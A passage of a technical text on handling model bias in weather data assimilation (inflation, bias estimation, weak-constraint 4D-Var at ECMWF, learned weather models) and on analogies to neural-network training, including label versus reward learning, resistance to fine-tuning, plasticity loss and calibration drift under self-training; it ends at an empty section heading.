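Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* shows that, if the observations are unbiased, an update with gain K leaves a fraction 1 − K of the forecast's bias in the analysis. Suppose a forecast is 1 degree too warm and also has random errors with a variance of 1, and the observation error variance R is 1. The ordinary gain of 0.5 leaves a bias of 0.5 degrees and an average squared error of 0.75. Inflating the assumed forecast variance P to 2 raises the gain to 0.67, which minimizes the average squared error. The bias falls to 0.33 degrees and the squared error to 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a forecast without bias. A gain of 1 would remove the bias but leave all of the instrument's noise in the analysis.

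In a cycle, the model adds its bias again at every forecast. If it adds d degrees each time, the bias of the analysis settles at d × (1 − K)/K, the same formula as for the lag on Schmidt's ramp. The bias therefore depends on the number and quality of the observations, so a change in the instruments can look like a change in the climate. Dee, in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation*, gives an example from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which was preparing a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made with a single model. When a trial run left out one satellite instrument for three months in early 1995, the average temperature correction in the upper stratosphere jumped by about 0.5°C. The jump came from the model's persistent warm bias at those heights, which the instrument had been correcting, and not from a change in the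 atmosphere.

An ensemble's spread does not show its model's bias, because every member runs the same model. Li, Kalnay and colleagues (2009), in *Accounting for Model Errors in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, ran a 30-member filter with a coarse global model. When the same model generated the "truth", the typical error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 kilometres up, was 2.4 metres. The error rose to 50 metres when the truth came from a reanalysis of the real atmosphere, but the ensemble's spread hardly changed.

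### Random noise in the forecast step

The simplest model-error term is the process noise used in the spacecraft filters, which becomes additive inflation in an ensemble. It treats model error as purely random with a mean of zero. Raanes, Carrassi and Bertino (2015), in *Extending the Square Root Method to Account for Additive Forecast Noise*, call this assumption highly unrealistic but defensible, because model error has many unknown sources and the assumption keeps the problem tractable.

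Drawing the noise separately for each member adds sampling error. If P and Q are both 1, the variance should rise to 2. But with 20 members, the draws vary by chance and correlate by chance with the members' existing deviations, so the variance is typically off by about 0.56. Raanes, Carrassi and Bertino instead multiply the deviations by a matrix that gives the intended covariance exactly. In this example, with one unknown, that means multiplying every deviation by 1.41. With many unknowns, the method works only in the directions the ensemble covers, and noise in the other directions needs separate treatment. In tests on simple models, their method outperformed random draws and multiplicative inflation.

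Stochastic physics puts the randomness inside the model. A weather model cannot resolve individual clouds or small eddies, so it uses approximate formulas, called parametrisations, for their average effect. One of ECMWF's schemes multiplies the rates of change from these formulas by random factors. Another randomly feeds some kinetic energy back into the simulated flow. The first scheme's perturbations vary with the weather because they are large only where the formulas produce large rates of change. But random factors that average 1 leave the average rate of change roughly unchanged, and they cannot add a process that the model lacks.

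### Estimating the bias along with the state

Weather forecasters can also treat the bias as another unknown, as Hagar did with the changing closing speed. In the method that Dee and da Silva published in 1998, the filter keeps a running estimate of the forecast's bias and updates it with each reading:

new bias estimate = old bias estimate − L × (reading − corrected forecast)

The corrected forecast is the forecast minus the old bias estimate. The filter then subtracts the new bias estimate from the forecast and carries out an ordinary update. L is a second gain. Nobody knows the variance of the error in the bias estimate, so Dee sets it to a fraction γ of P, which gives

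L = γP / ((1 + γ)P + R)

With P and R both 1 and γ = 0.5, L is 0.2. If every forecast is 2 degrees too warm and the readings are exact, the bias estimate is 0.4 after one reading, 0.72 after two and 1.79 after ten. A smaller γ makes the estimate adjust more slowly, and a larger one makes it noisier. When Dee and Todling applied the method to humidity in a global system, it almost eliminated the bias of the analysis relative to weather balloons and halved the bias of the six-hour forecast.

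Li and colleagues compared bias estimation with inflation in their imperfect model. The table gives the typical error in the 500 hPa height at the best setting they found for each method.

| Treatment of model error | Error (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Bias estimation | 33.9 |
| Additive inflation | 23.8 |
| Bias estimation and additive inflation | 17.3 |

Bias estimation on its own did worse than additive inflation because it does not account for errors that vary from day to day, so the ensemble still had too little spread. The two methods worked best together, and the best scaling factor for the added perturbations fell from 1.5 to 0.6 once the filter also removed bias.

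Li and colleagues got their lowest errors by estimating the bias beforehand from five years of six-hour forecasts and then adding a little noise. Their estimate included the parts of the bias that depend on the time of day and the weather situation. The method helped most in regions with few observations, where a filter has little data with which to estimate the bias. However, they trained the correction on the same reanalysis that they used as the truth, so the test could not reveal a bias in the reanalysis. They also expected model error to do much less damage in the finer models that weather centres use.

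### The weak-constraint cost function

ECMWF's main method, 4D-Var, fits a whole trajectory to the observations from a time window, usually 12 hours. In the standard version, the trajectory must obey the model exactly, a requirement called the strong constraint. The method can adjust only the state at the start of the window, so it has to treat every misfit as an error in that state.

Sasaki proposed a weak constraint in 1970, which allows the trajectory to depart from the model at a cost. At each step i,

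xᵢ = Mᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) + ηᵢ

where Mᵢ is the forecast model and ηᵢ is the model error at that step. Trémolet (2006), in *Accounting for an imperfect model in 4D-Var*, writes the cost function as

J = ½ (x₀ − xᵇ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − xᵇ) + ½ Σ ηᵢᵀ Qᵢ⁻¹ ηᵢ + ½ Σ (Hᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (Hᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The method looks for the x₀ and η that minimise J. The first term penalises a starting state x₀ that differs from the earlier forecast xᵇ, and B is the covariance matrix of that forecast's errors, which corresponds to P in the Kalman filter. The second term penalises departures from the model. The third penalises misfits to the observations yᵢ, where Hᵢ computes what the instruments should read if the state is xᵢ. For a single unknown, each term is a squared difference divided by twice its variance, so a smaller variance means a larger penalty for the same difference. As Q approaches zero, so does η, which restores the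 strong constraint.

Like the full covariance matrix that ensemble filters avoid storing, Q is far too large to specify entry by entry. Trémolet calculated that the world would need 250 million years to collect as many observations as ECMWF's Q would have entries. Forecasters therefore have to simplify Q. According to *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022), ECMWF holds η constant throughout each window. The simplest way to link the windows is to start each estimate of η from the previous one.

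Suppose the model of the water tank holds the temperature constant, the earlier forecast is 20 degrees, and the three readings in the window are 20, 22 and 24 degrees. B, R and Q are all 1. Under the strong constraint, the best fit is a flat line at 21.5 degrees, which is too warm at the start of the window and too cold at the end. Its cost is 5.5. With a constant η, the best fit rises by about 1.5 degrees per step, from 20.4 to 23.3, and the cost falls to 1.5, most of which is the penalty on η. With Q = 0.01, η is only 0.05 and the line is almost flat again.

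### ECMWF's cold stratosphere

By 2019, ECMWF's short forecasts were about 0.6°C too cold between roughly 18 and 31 kilometres up, and up to 0.6°C too warm above that. Laloyaux and Bonavita (2020), in *Improving the handling of model bias in data assimilation*, trace part of the growth in these errors to model upgrades. The bias increased in 2016, when ECMWF refined the grid from 16 to 9 kilometres, and again in 2017, when it revised the treatment of radiation.

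ECMWF had used weak-constraint 4D-Var since 2009, with little benefit. To estimate Q, it had run pairs of 12-hour forecasts from the same starting state with different stochastic physics, and measured how they differed. These differences had about the same spatial scale as the errors in the starting state, so for almost any misfit, the method could not separate model error from error in the starting state. Using it throughout the atmosphere would have made the forecasts unacceptably worse, so ECMWF restricted it to the upper stratosphere.

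Laloyaux and Bonavita describe a new Q, calculated from the model errors that the old system had estimated. Its patterns are much larger, extending over thousands of kilometres, and change slowly. The method can then attribute broad, persistent misfits to the model and smaller, short-lived ones to the starting state. The new Q also contained spurious long-range correlations. Laloyaux and Bonavita removed these by localisation, tapering the horizontal correlations to zero between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres.

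In high-resolution tests that began in October 2018, the new version reduced the average error of the short forecasts by up to 50%. In a separate test at lower resolution, the average error of the Northern Hemisphere analysis at 50 hPa, about 20 kilometres up, shrank from −0.55°C to −0.39°C. Without further correction, the model drifted back towards its own cold climate during the ten-day forecast. When Laloyaux and Bonavita kept applying the estimated η for all ten days, the average error barely increased.

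ECMWF introduced the new version on 30 June 2020, only in the stratosphere and only within the assimilation cycle. *Reviewing weak-constraint 4D-Var in the stratosphere*, by Laloyaux, Polichtchouk and Dahoui, covers the first two years. The short forecasts had been more than 0.5°C too cold at around 50 hPa before the change, and they were much less biased afterwards. The same upgrade also made the model's vertical interpolation more accurate, so weak-constraint 4D-Var accounts for only part of the improvement. The method's corrections closely matched the measured bias of uncorrected forecasts, which is better evidence that it works. When the polar stratosphere suddenly warmed at the end of December 2020, the model became too warm there instead of too cold, and the correction changed with it.

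### Biased models and biased instruments

Suppose a thermometer reads on average 1 degree below the forecast. The forecast may be 1 degree too warm, or the thermometer may read 1 degree too low. The average innovation is the instrument's bias minus the forecast's, so it is −1 degree in both cases, and more data from this thermometer cannot distinguish them. If the filter attributes the bias to the wrong source, it pulls the analysis towards the biased one.

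The problem is serious for satellites, whose radiation measurements are often also biased. Many weather centres estimate these biases during assimilation, using the forecast and the other observations as a reference. If the forecast is biased, some of its bias ends up in the correction to the satellite data. The corrected data then agree with the forecast and can no longer correct it, much as pseudo-labels agree with the classifier that produced them. According to slides from CERFACS (2017), a French research centre, adjusting the data to make up for a model error biases the analysis, reinforces the model's error and worsens the fit to good observations.

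Forecasters therefore need some observations that they trust without correction, called anchor observations. The most important are weather balloons and radio occultation, in which satellites measure how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Radio occultation provides about 3,000 temperature profiles a day, spread evenly around the globe, and ECMWF relied on it to identify the cold bias. Laloyaux and Bonavita consider it an open question how many anchor observations are needed.

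The benefit of an anchor depends on its precision. In the one-number version of the theory that Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations*, develop, the reference for the satellite is a weighted average of the forecast and the anchor. The fraction of the forecast's bias that remains in this reference is

R / (P + R)

where R is the anchor's variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the bias remains. If the anchor's variance is a tenth of the forecast's, 9% remains. An overconfident filter uses a P that is too small, so it relies too little on the anchor here as well.

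Model bias accumulates during the window, so anchor readings near the end reveal more of it and improve the satellite correction. However, Fowler and colleagues found that precise late readings can also transfer more of the model's bias to the estimated starting state. An anchor helps only if the model bias at its location is similar to the bias where the satellite takes its measurements. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (2023) concludes that regions with few anchors may be more vulnerable to model bias. Anchor readings can be biased too, and weather centres usually correct balloon data for known biases beforehand.

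Sometimes the pattern of the innovations indicates whether a bias comes from the model or the observations. At ECMWF, the difference between one satellite channel's measurements and the forecasts varied with the seasons, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. An instrument fault would be unlikely to follow the seasons, and independent measurements confirmed that the error was in the model. Without such evidence, Dee advises that it may be safest not to correct the bias. Fowler and colleagues say that very few centres have successfully corrected model bias.

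### Learned weather models in the cycle

Neural networks trained on decades of reanalysis can now match or outperform physics-based models on many measures of forecast accuracy, using a fraction of the computation. This would allow much larger ensembles, but a filter also requires small differences between members to grow as real forecast errors do.

Selz and Craig found in 2023 that the machine-learned weather model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors known as the butterfly effect. This may be partly because developers usually train such models to minimise the average squared error. A model can lower that error by smoothing out fine details it can't predict, which also damps small differences between forecasts. The effect on a filter could be large. If error variance grows by 20% between readings in the model but doubles in reality, the filter's gain without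 inflation settles at 0.17 instead of the correct 0.5.

*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues, 2024) tested five learned or partly learned models. Each filter had 80 members, with localisation and spread relaxation. It received only surface pressure readings, every six hours, and had to infer the rest of the atmosphere's state from the ensemble's covariances. A physics-based model ran stably for the full two months, but four of the five learned or partly learned models diverged within four weeks, including one that had at first been more accurate than the physics-based model.

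Too little spread was only part of the explanation. Small-scale noise also built up in the forecasts with each correction, and the models could not remove it. When Slivinski and colleagues filtered this noise out of the corrections to one model, GraphCast, it became stable, but its errors in the 500 hPa height were nearly three times those of the physics-based model. GraphCast still fitted the surface pressure readings about as well as the physics-based model did, so checking only those innovations would have missed the problem. The correlations between surface pressure and the air above had become too weak for the readings to correct the rest of the state.

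The only learned model that remained stable was a version of NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network. This version adds random fields during the forecast, and its developers trained it partly on a score that rewards realistic spread. The version without these features diverged within two weeks. This suggests that randomness helps, although the stable version also had a coarser grid. Its errors were still larger than the physics-based model's, by 20% in one part of the paper and 30–40% in another.

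Other experiments went better. Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett kept the learned model FourCastNet stable in a filter, but with observations simulated from a reanalysis. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) ran the model ClimaX for two years with 20 ensemble members. The system stayed stable throughout when the form of relaxation and its setting were suitable. In some runs, however, the error rose and the spread fell from April 2017 onwards at every setting tried, so a test of a month or two would not have revealed the problem.

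*Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* used GraphCast only for the ensemble's deviations from its centre. A physics-based model produced the main forecast, and every six hours the system moved the ensemble's centre to the new analysis from that model. In a month-long test with real observations, including satellite data, the GraphCast ensemble kept nearly the same spread as a physics-based ensemble with the same inflation settings. Several earlier systems with learned models had needed extra inflation. The forecasts were slightly more accurate than those of the fully physics-based system, except near the top of the model.

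GraphCast had diverged in the surface-pressure test, so the design of the system evidently matters a lot. This system had many more observations and a physics-based model to keep the centre of the ensemble realistic, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Both ensembles still had too little spread for their errors, probably because of sampling error and model error that neither represented. Newer generative models produce a range of possible forecasts and can represent uncertainty directly, but it is not yet clear how to use them in existing assimilation systems.

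### Learning the model's errors

A neural network can also correct a physics-based model instead of replacing it. *Batched NN 4D-Var* (Farchi, Chrust and colleagues, 2026) adds a network's output to ECMWF's model during the forecast, so the correction can vary with the weather. The network has about 1.2 million weights, which 4D-Var estimates from the observations. The cost function penalises changes to both the weights and the starting state.

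The network first learned from past analysis corrections, which reduced errors in forecasts for 2025 by up to about 4%. Farchi and colleagues then continued training it on observations from 2024, one window at a time, in chronological order. With 48-hour windows, errors in the 500 hPa height fell by more than 10% for forecasts up to three days ahead. But each of these forecasts began three hours into a window the network had already trained on, so its training data included up to 45 hours of the weather it was predicting. The network's forecasts for 2025 got steadily worse as this training continued.

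Model errors change with the seasons and the weather, so a network that learns in chronological order keeps adapting to the latest conditions. A heavier penalty on changing the weights would make the network retain more from earlier windows but learn more slowly. An engineer makes the same trade-off when setting Q.

Farchi and colleagues instead processed the windows in random order, several at a time, and changed the weights by each batch's average correction. Networks trained this way consistently improved the forecasts for 2025, and larger batches made the training faster and less noisy. To allow the random order, they fixed the starting state of each window at an existing analysis, which also prevented the method from attributing model errors to the starting state. The drawback is that the observations are used twice, once in that analysis and again in training, and Farchi and colleagues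 could not fully settle whether this is statistically valid.

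## Neural networks trained by a Kalman filter and by gradient descent

Farchi and colleagues used 4D-Var to estimate a neural network's weights from weather observations. A Kalman filter can also estimate the weights, one example at a time. The weights become the state, each labelled example becomes an observation, and the filter's variance describes how uncertain the weights are. A network trained this way can diverge in the same sense as a spacecraft filter. But developers train almost all large AI models by gradient descent, which keeps no variance. If such a model responds poorly to corrections, the cause must be something else.

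### Weights as the state

Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks*, describe a method called LO-FI. It assumes that the best weights change a little between examples:

new weights = γ × old weights + random noise of variance q

With γ = 1 and q = 0, the filter assumes that one fixed set of weights is right for all the data, much as the water tank's filter assumed a constant temperature. The noise q is the same quantity as the model-error variance Q. Chang and colleagues add it to preserve the network's "plasticity", its ability to keep learning. Setting γ below 1 stops the noise from making the variance grow without limit.

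For each example, the filter compares the network's output with the label and moves the weights by the gain times the difference. The output is not a linear function of the weights, so the method uses an extended Kalman filter, which makes a linear approximation around the current weights.

Chang and colleagues' main image classifier has 648,010 weights, so its full covariance matrix would have about 420 billion entries. LO-FI instead stores an approximate inverse of the matrix as a diagonal plus ten columns, which takes about 7 million numbers. More than ten columns brought little benefit.

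In one test, the classifier had to recognise items of clothing, and every 300 examples the experimenters switched to a new random order for the pixels in all the images. LO-FI had no information about when the changes came, but it adapted to each new order faster than filters that ignore the covariances between weights, and faster than gradient descent with a store of recent examples.

### Inflation and forgetting

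Chang and colleagues also tried three kinds of inflation to compensate for errors such as those from the straight-line approximation. The simplest is ordinary multiplicative inflation. Another discounts the past examples but not the filter's starting assumptions, so it also pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The third widens the variance in a similar way but leaves the weights unchanged.

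They concluded that inflation does not seem to improve results. They refer to regression tests, but the figures they cite come from classifying clothing images after 500 examples. With ten columns, the error rate was 30.8% without inflation and between 30.6% and 32.5% with it, and the standard errors were around one percentage point. With twenty columns, inflation raised the error rate from 28.7% to between 31.1% and 32.7%.

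The images in this test did not change over time, and a filter that discounts old readings of a constant quantity loses accuracy, as in Schmidt's example. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether inflation would help when the data change.

A network trained by a filter needs some way to discount old data. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026) explains that without process noise, the covariance of the weights shrinks with new data until the gain vanishes and learning stops. This nearly describes filter divergence in a neural network. A filter without process noise is equivalent to a form of gradient descent whose learning rate after t examples is 1/(t + 1). The gain on Schmidt's ramp fell in the same way. Adding process noise gives a larger or constant learning rate.

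A filter with a forgetting factor of 0.9 divides the covariance by 0.9 at each step, which is equivalent to an inflation factor λ of 1.11. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) runs several predictors with different forgetting factors and gives more weight to those that have recently forecast well, so it doesn't have to choose one memory length in advance. Its predictors use least squares rather than a neural network.

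*FraudFox* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fraudulent orders, rejects a fixed noise term because the right amount of noise is hard to estimate and to reduce to one number. Instead, it adjusts the gain for each example based on how long ago the customer placed the order. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) tests different values of Q on a regression problem whose true parameters change, and notes that an ideal method would adjust Q as it runs. Jazwinski and Bailie's rule adjusted Q this way for spacecraft in 1967.

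In *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026) track correlations between a network's neurons, which earlier methods of this type left out. They treat the layers as time steps, carry means and covariances forward through them, and work backwards from the label to update the weights. Their method was generally more accurate than similar ones in tests that included changing data and adapting a robot's control model. However, the Bayesian update they start from gives the same answer regardless of the order of the examples, so it does not by itself favour recent ones.

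*Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the Kalman filter to in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In a simple simulation, the filter's variance shrank within a few examples, while its estimate took longer to converge. The paper calls this "covariance collapse" and presents it as normal. The collapse is harmless as long as the reported variance still covers the remaining error, but a filter with a wrong model would look the same at this stage.

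### Confidence in weights and confidence in answers

A classifier trained by a Kalman filter has two kinds of confidence, which affect learning differently. The variance P describes its confidence in its weights, and the probability p describes its confidence in an answer.

Suppose the classifier answers a yes/no question and gives "yes" a probability p. Chang and colleagues compute the observation-error variance as R = p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, R is only 0.0099, so the filter treats the label as very precise.

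Now suppose that a single weight directly sets the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. A small change in the weight changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor cancels against R, which leaves

change in weight = new variance × (label − p)

1 / new variance = 1/P + p(1 − p)

where the label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the right answer is "yes", P is 1 and p is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.4. If p is 0.01, it rises by 0.98, so a confident mistake gets a larger correction than an unsure guess. But if P is 0.01 as well, the weight rises by only 0.0099. It is confidence in the weights that makes this classifier unresponsive, and confidence in the wrong answer actually makes the correction larger.

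### Gradient descent as a fixed gain

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error. The size of the step is the gradient multiplied by a learning rate.

If the loss for the water tank is half the squared difference between the reading and the estimate, gradient descent moves the estimate by the learning rate times the innovation, so the learning rate acts as the gain. A rate of 0.1 is still 0.1 after a million readings unless the developer changes it. Developers usually lower the rate during a training run, but they set it again when they fine-tune the model later.

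Some optimisers, such as Adam, scale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. This scaling does not measure how far the weight might be from its best value, so it can't replace the Kalman filter's covariance matrix, P.

### A supplied label and a reward

Without P, a model's confidence in its answers can still affect how fast it learns. The effect depends on whether the developer supplies the right answer or only scores the model's own attempts.

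Suppose a language model gives the right answer a probability p of 0.01. If the developer supplies that answer as a label, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p. The slope of this loss with respect to the right answer's logit is −(1 − p), so gradient descent pushes the logit up with a strength of

1 − p = 0.99

which is almost the largest possible value. At p = 0.5 the push would be 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it would be 0.01. A model that is confidently wrong therefore gets a strong correction.

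Now suppose the developer lets the model answer and gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. The model produces the right answer with probability p, and only then does its logit get a push of 1 − p. The average push is

p × (1 − p) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

which is a hundred times weaker than with a label. Many methods subtract the average reward first, which makes learning less noisy but leaves the average push the same. Some also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With enough attempts, this raises the average push to about 0.1, still a tenth of the push from a label.

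The next table shows how long each kind of training takes to raise the right answer's probability to 50%. It assumes two possible answers, a learning rate of 0.1, and training that changes only the right answer's logit. The reward column uses the average update at every step.

| Starting probability of the right answer | Push with a label | Average push with a reward | Steps with labels | Steps with rewards |
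|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 31 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 56 | 1,080 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 79 | 10,100 |

Each tenfold fall in the starting probability adds about 24 steps to training with labels, but makes training with rewards eight to ten times longer. Real training is also less smooth than these averages. If p is 0.01 and the model attempts a question sixteen times, there is an 85% chance that every attempt is wrong, in which case that question does not move the model towards the right answer.

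Of the two kinds of training, only learning from rewards resembles a filter with a vanishing gain, and the mechanism is different. An overconfident filter gives too little weight to observations that contradict it, whereas a model that learns from rewards rarely produces the answer that would contradict it. Making the model's probabilities more even would help because it would try the right answer more often, and the average update to its weights would grow with p, the probability of that answer. The counterpart of inflation here acts on the model's answers rather than on its weights.

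A network with a variance for its weights can also use that variance to explore. Chang and colleagues tested LO-FI on a task in which a network guesses handwritten digits and learns only whether each guess was right. In one version, the network made a random guess 10% of the time. In another, it drew new weights from the filter's distribution before each guess, so its guesses varied most where the weights were uncertain. The second version earned much more reward over 8,000 guesses.

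### Which parts correspond

The table compares the parts of a filter with their nearest counterparts in the two kinds of network. "Exact" means that the quantity has the same role in the update, even if its computed value is approximate.

| Part of the filter | Network trained by a Kalman filter | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast variance (P) | Exact: the variance of the weights | Absent: entropy describes the model's answers, not its weights |
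| Gain (K) | Exact: computed from P and R | Partial: the developer chooses the learning rate |
| Observation | Exact: a labelled example | Exact for a supplied label, partial for an outside reward, absent if the model makes its own labels |
| Model error (Q) | Exact: the noise q | Partial: a constant learning rate also discounts old examples, but it contains no estimate of the model's error |
| Ensemble | Partial: sets of weights drawn from the filter's distribution | Partial: separately trained copies, whose spread does not affect the size of an update |

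Sixteen answers from one language model resemble an ensemble less closely than sixteen trained copies of the model do. The answers all come from the same weights, so they vary only as much as the model's probabilities allow, and an error in the weights affects all of them.

The innovation check also carries over only in part. Chang and colleagues estimate R for regression from a running average of the squared prediction errors, much as forecasters do with innovations. A developer who trains by gradient descent can measure the same errors on labelled examples, but gradient descent has no P to correct, so the developer has to decide what to change.

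### Resistance to fine-tuning

A large gradient at a logit still has to propagate back through the network and change its weights. Long training might make that harder, even with a constant learning rate.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a language model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, its first and much longer training stage, on general text. They fine-tuned models in three stages, saved a copy after each, and collected the copies' answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the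 two directions used different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but deteriorated faster when trained on the bad ones and ended up worse. The early drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

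Ji and colleagues use dataset size to explain why the models return so easily to their earlier behaviour. In their theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one. A Kalman filter with no model-error term behaves a little like this, since a long history outweighs a few new readings. But a filter with a tiny gain would respond slowly to any new reading, whereas these models changed quickly after a few hundred bad examples.

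*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more text, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on reasoning and general questions. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

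The cause seems to be that a longer-trained model loses more of its earlier ability for a given change in its weights, which is the opposite of a vanishing gain. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining got worse by a larger amount. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. A developer can protect the earlier ability by choosing a lower learning rate, and therefore a lower gain, but the model may then learn too little from the new examples.

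### Loss of plasticity

Researchers have known for more than two decades that long training can make a network worse at learning new things, an effect now called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that it tends to appear after extended training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Most of the evidence came from small networks and artificial tasks.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that store the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its predictions improved.

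At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for its onset:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × N^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and N is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8.

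The formula predicts an onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures are compatible with what Springer and colleagues found, but they are extrapolated from much smaller models, and the two experiments measured different things. The effect was also so small that differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid it.

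A falling learning rate cannot explain the decline, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues restarted the optimiser for every language and held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline did not require sudden changes of language.

The cause of the plasticity loss remains unclear. In a model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, which would leave less of the network available for new learning. But the 12-million-weight model lost plasticity most severely while its share of inactive units stopped rising. Neither the size of the weights nor the behaviour of the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, consistently matched the decline.

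Shrink-and-Perturb, one proposed remedy, adds random noise to a network's weights, much as additive inflation perturbs the members of an ensemble. The added spread raises the gain in an ensemble, but noise doesn't change the learning rate of a single network trained by gradient descent. It could help only by changing the network itself, for example by reactivating inactive units. Continual Backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, does this more directly by resetting units that contribute little.

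Another remedy is stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, as a γ below 1 does in LO-FI. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Han and colleagues that stronger decay can make a language model easier to adapt later, although the model then predicts its pretraining data less well. Schmidt's compensated filters had a similar drawback.

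## A language model fine-tuned on its own answers

The networks in the previous section learned from external labels or rewards. Sumit and colleagues built a loop in which the model trains only on its own answers, so any change in its confidence comes from the loop itself.

### The five-round experiment

Sumit and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each round, the model gave one short answer to each of the same 3,000 questions from two public question sets. The researchers then fine-tuned it on those answers for two passes, without checking whether the answers were right. They ran five rounds and repeated the main versions of the loop with three random seeds.

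To measure the effect, the researchers gave every version of the model the same 600 multiple-choice questions, none of which were in the training set. The model's confidence was the probability of the option it chose, corrected for its general tendency to choose certain option letters.

The starting model was already overconfident, with 96% average confidence and 57% accuracy, so its confidence had little room to rise. Any treatment that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement, even one that lowered it far too much. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the model first by dividing its logits by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, T = 2 lowers the 97% to 77% and T = 3 lowers it to 60%, but the model still favours the same option.

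They fitted the temperature T on half of the test questions, using the correct answers, and got an average of 10.5. They then applied the same temperature to the fifth-round model and compared its average confidence with its accuracy on the other half. They call the difference calibration drift. A positive drift means the model has become overconfident since the start, and a negative drift means it has become underconfident.

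Over five rounds, accuracy fell from 0.573 to 0.567, and discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell from 0.711 to 0.704. Both changes are small enough to be noise. The drift was +0.049, so a model that was right 57% of the time reported a confidence of about 62%. This overconfidence would have been easy to miss without the calibrated start, because the uncalibrated error rose by only 0.015.

The most confident answers also became less reliable. Among the 120 questions with the highest confidence, a fifth of the total, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, so the number of wrong answers rose from 16 to about 24. A user who relied on the model only when it was most confident would have encountered about 50% more mistakes, although its overall accuracy had barely changed.

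### Why self-training need not raise confidence

Suppose a developer trains a model with the usual cross-entropy loss on exact samples from its own distribution. An answer y appears with probability p(y), and training on it pushes the weights in the direction ∇ln p(y), which equals ∇p(y)/p(y). The average push is

Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9, for example, 90% of the samples push that answer's logit up with a strength of 0.1, and the other 10% push it down with a strength of 0.9. The two cancel.

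On average, then, the model should not change, unlike the water tank's filter, which became more confident when it received its own forecasts as readings. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) likewise call plain self-training a fixed point in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. The proof covers only the average update from the current weights, so chance differences between samples can still change the model.

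### Truncation and repetition

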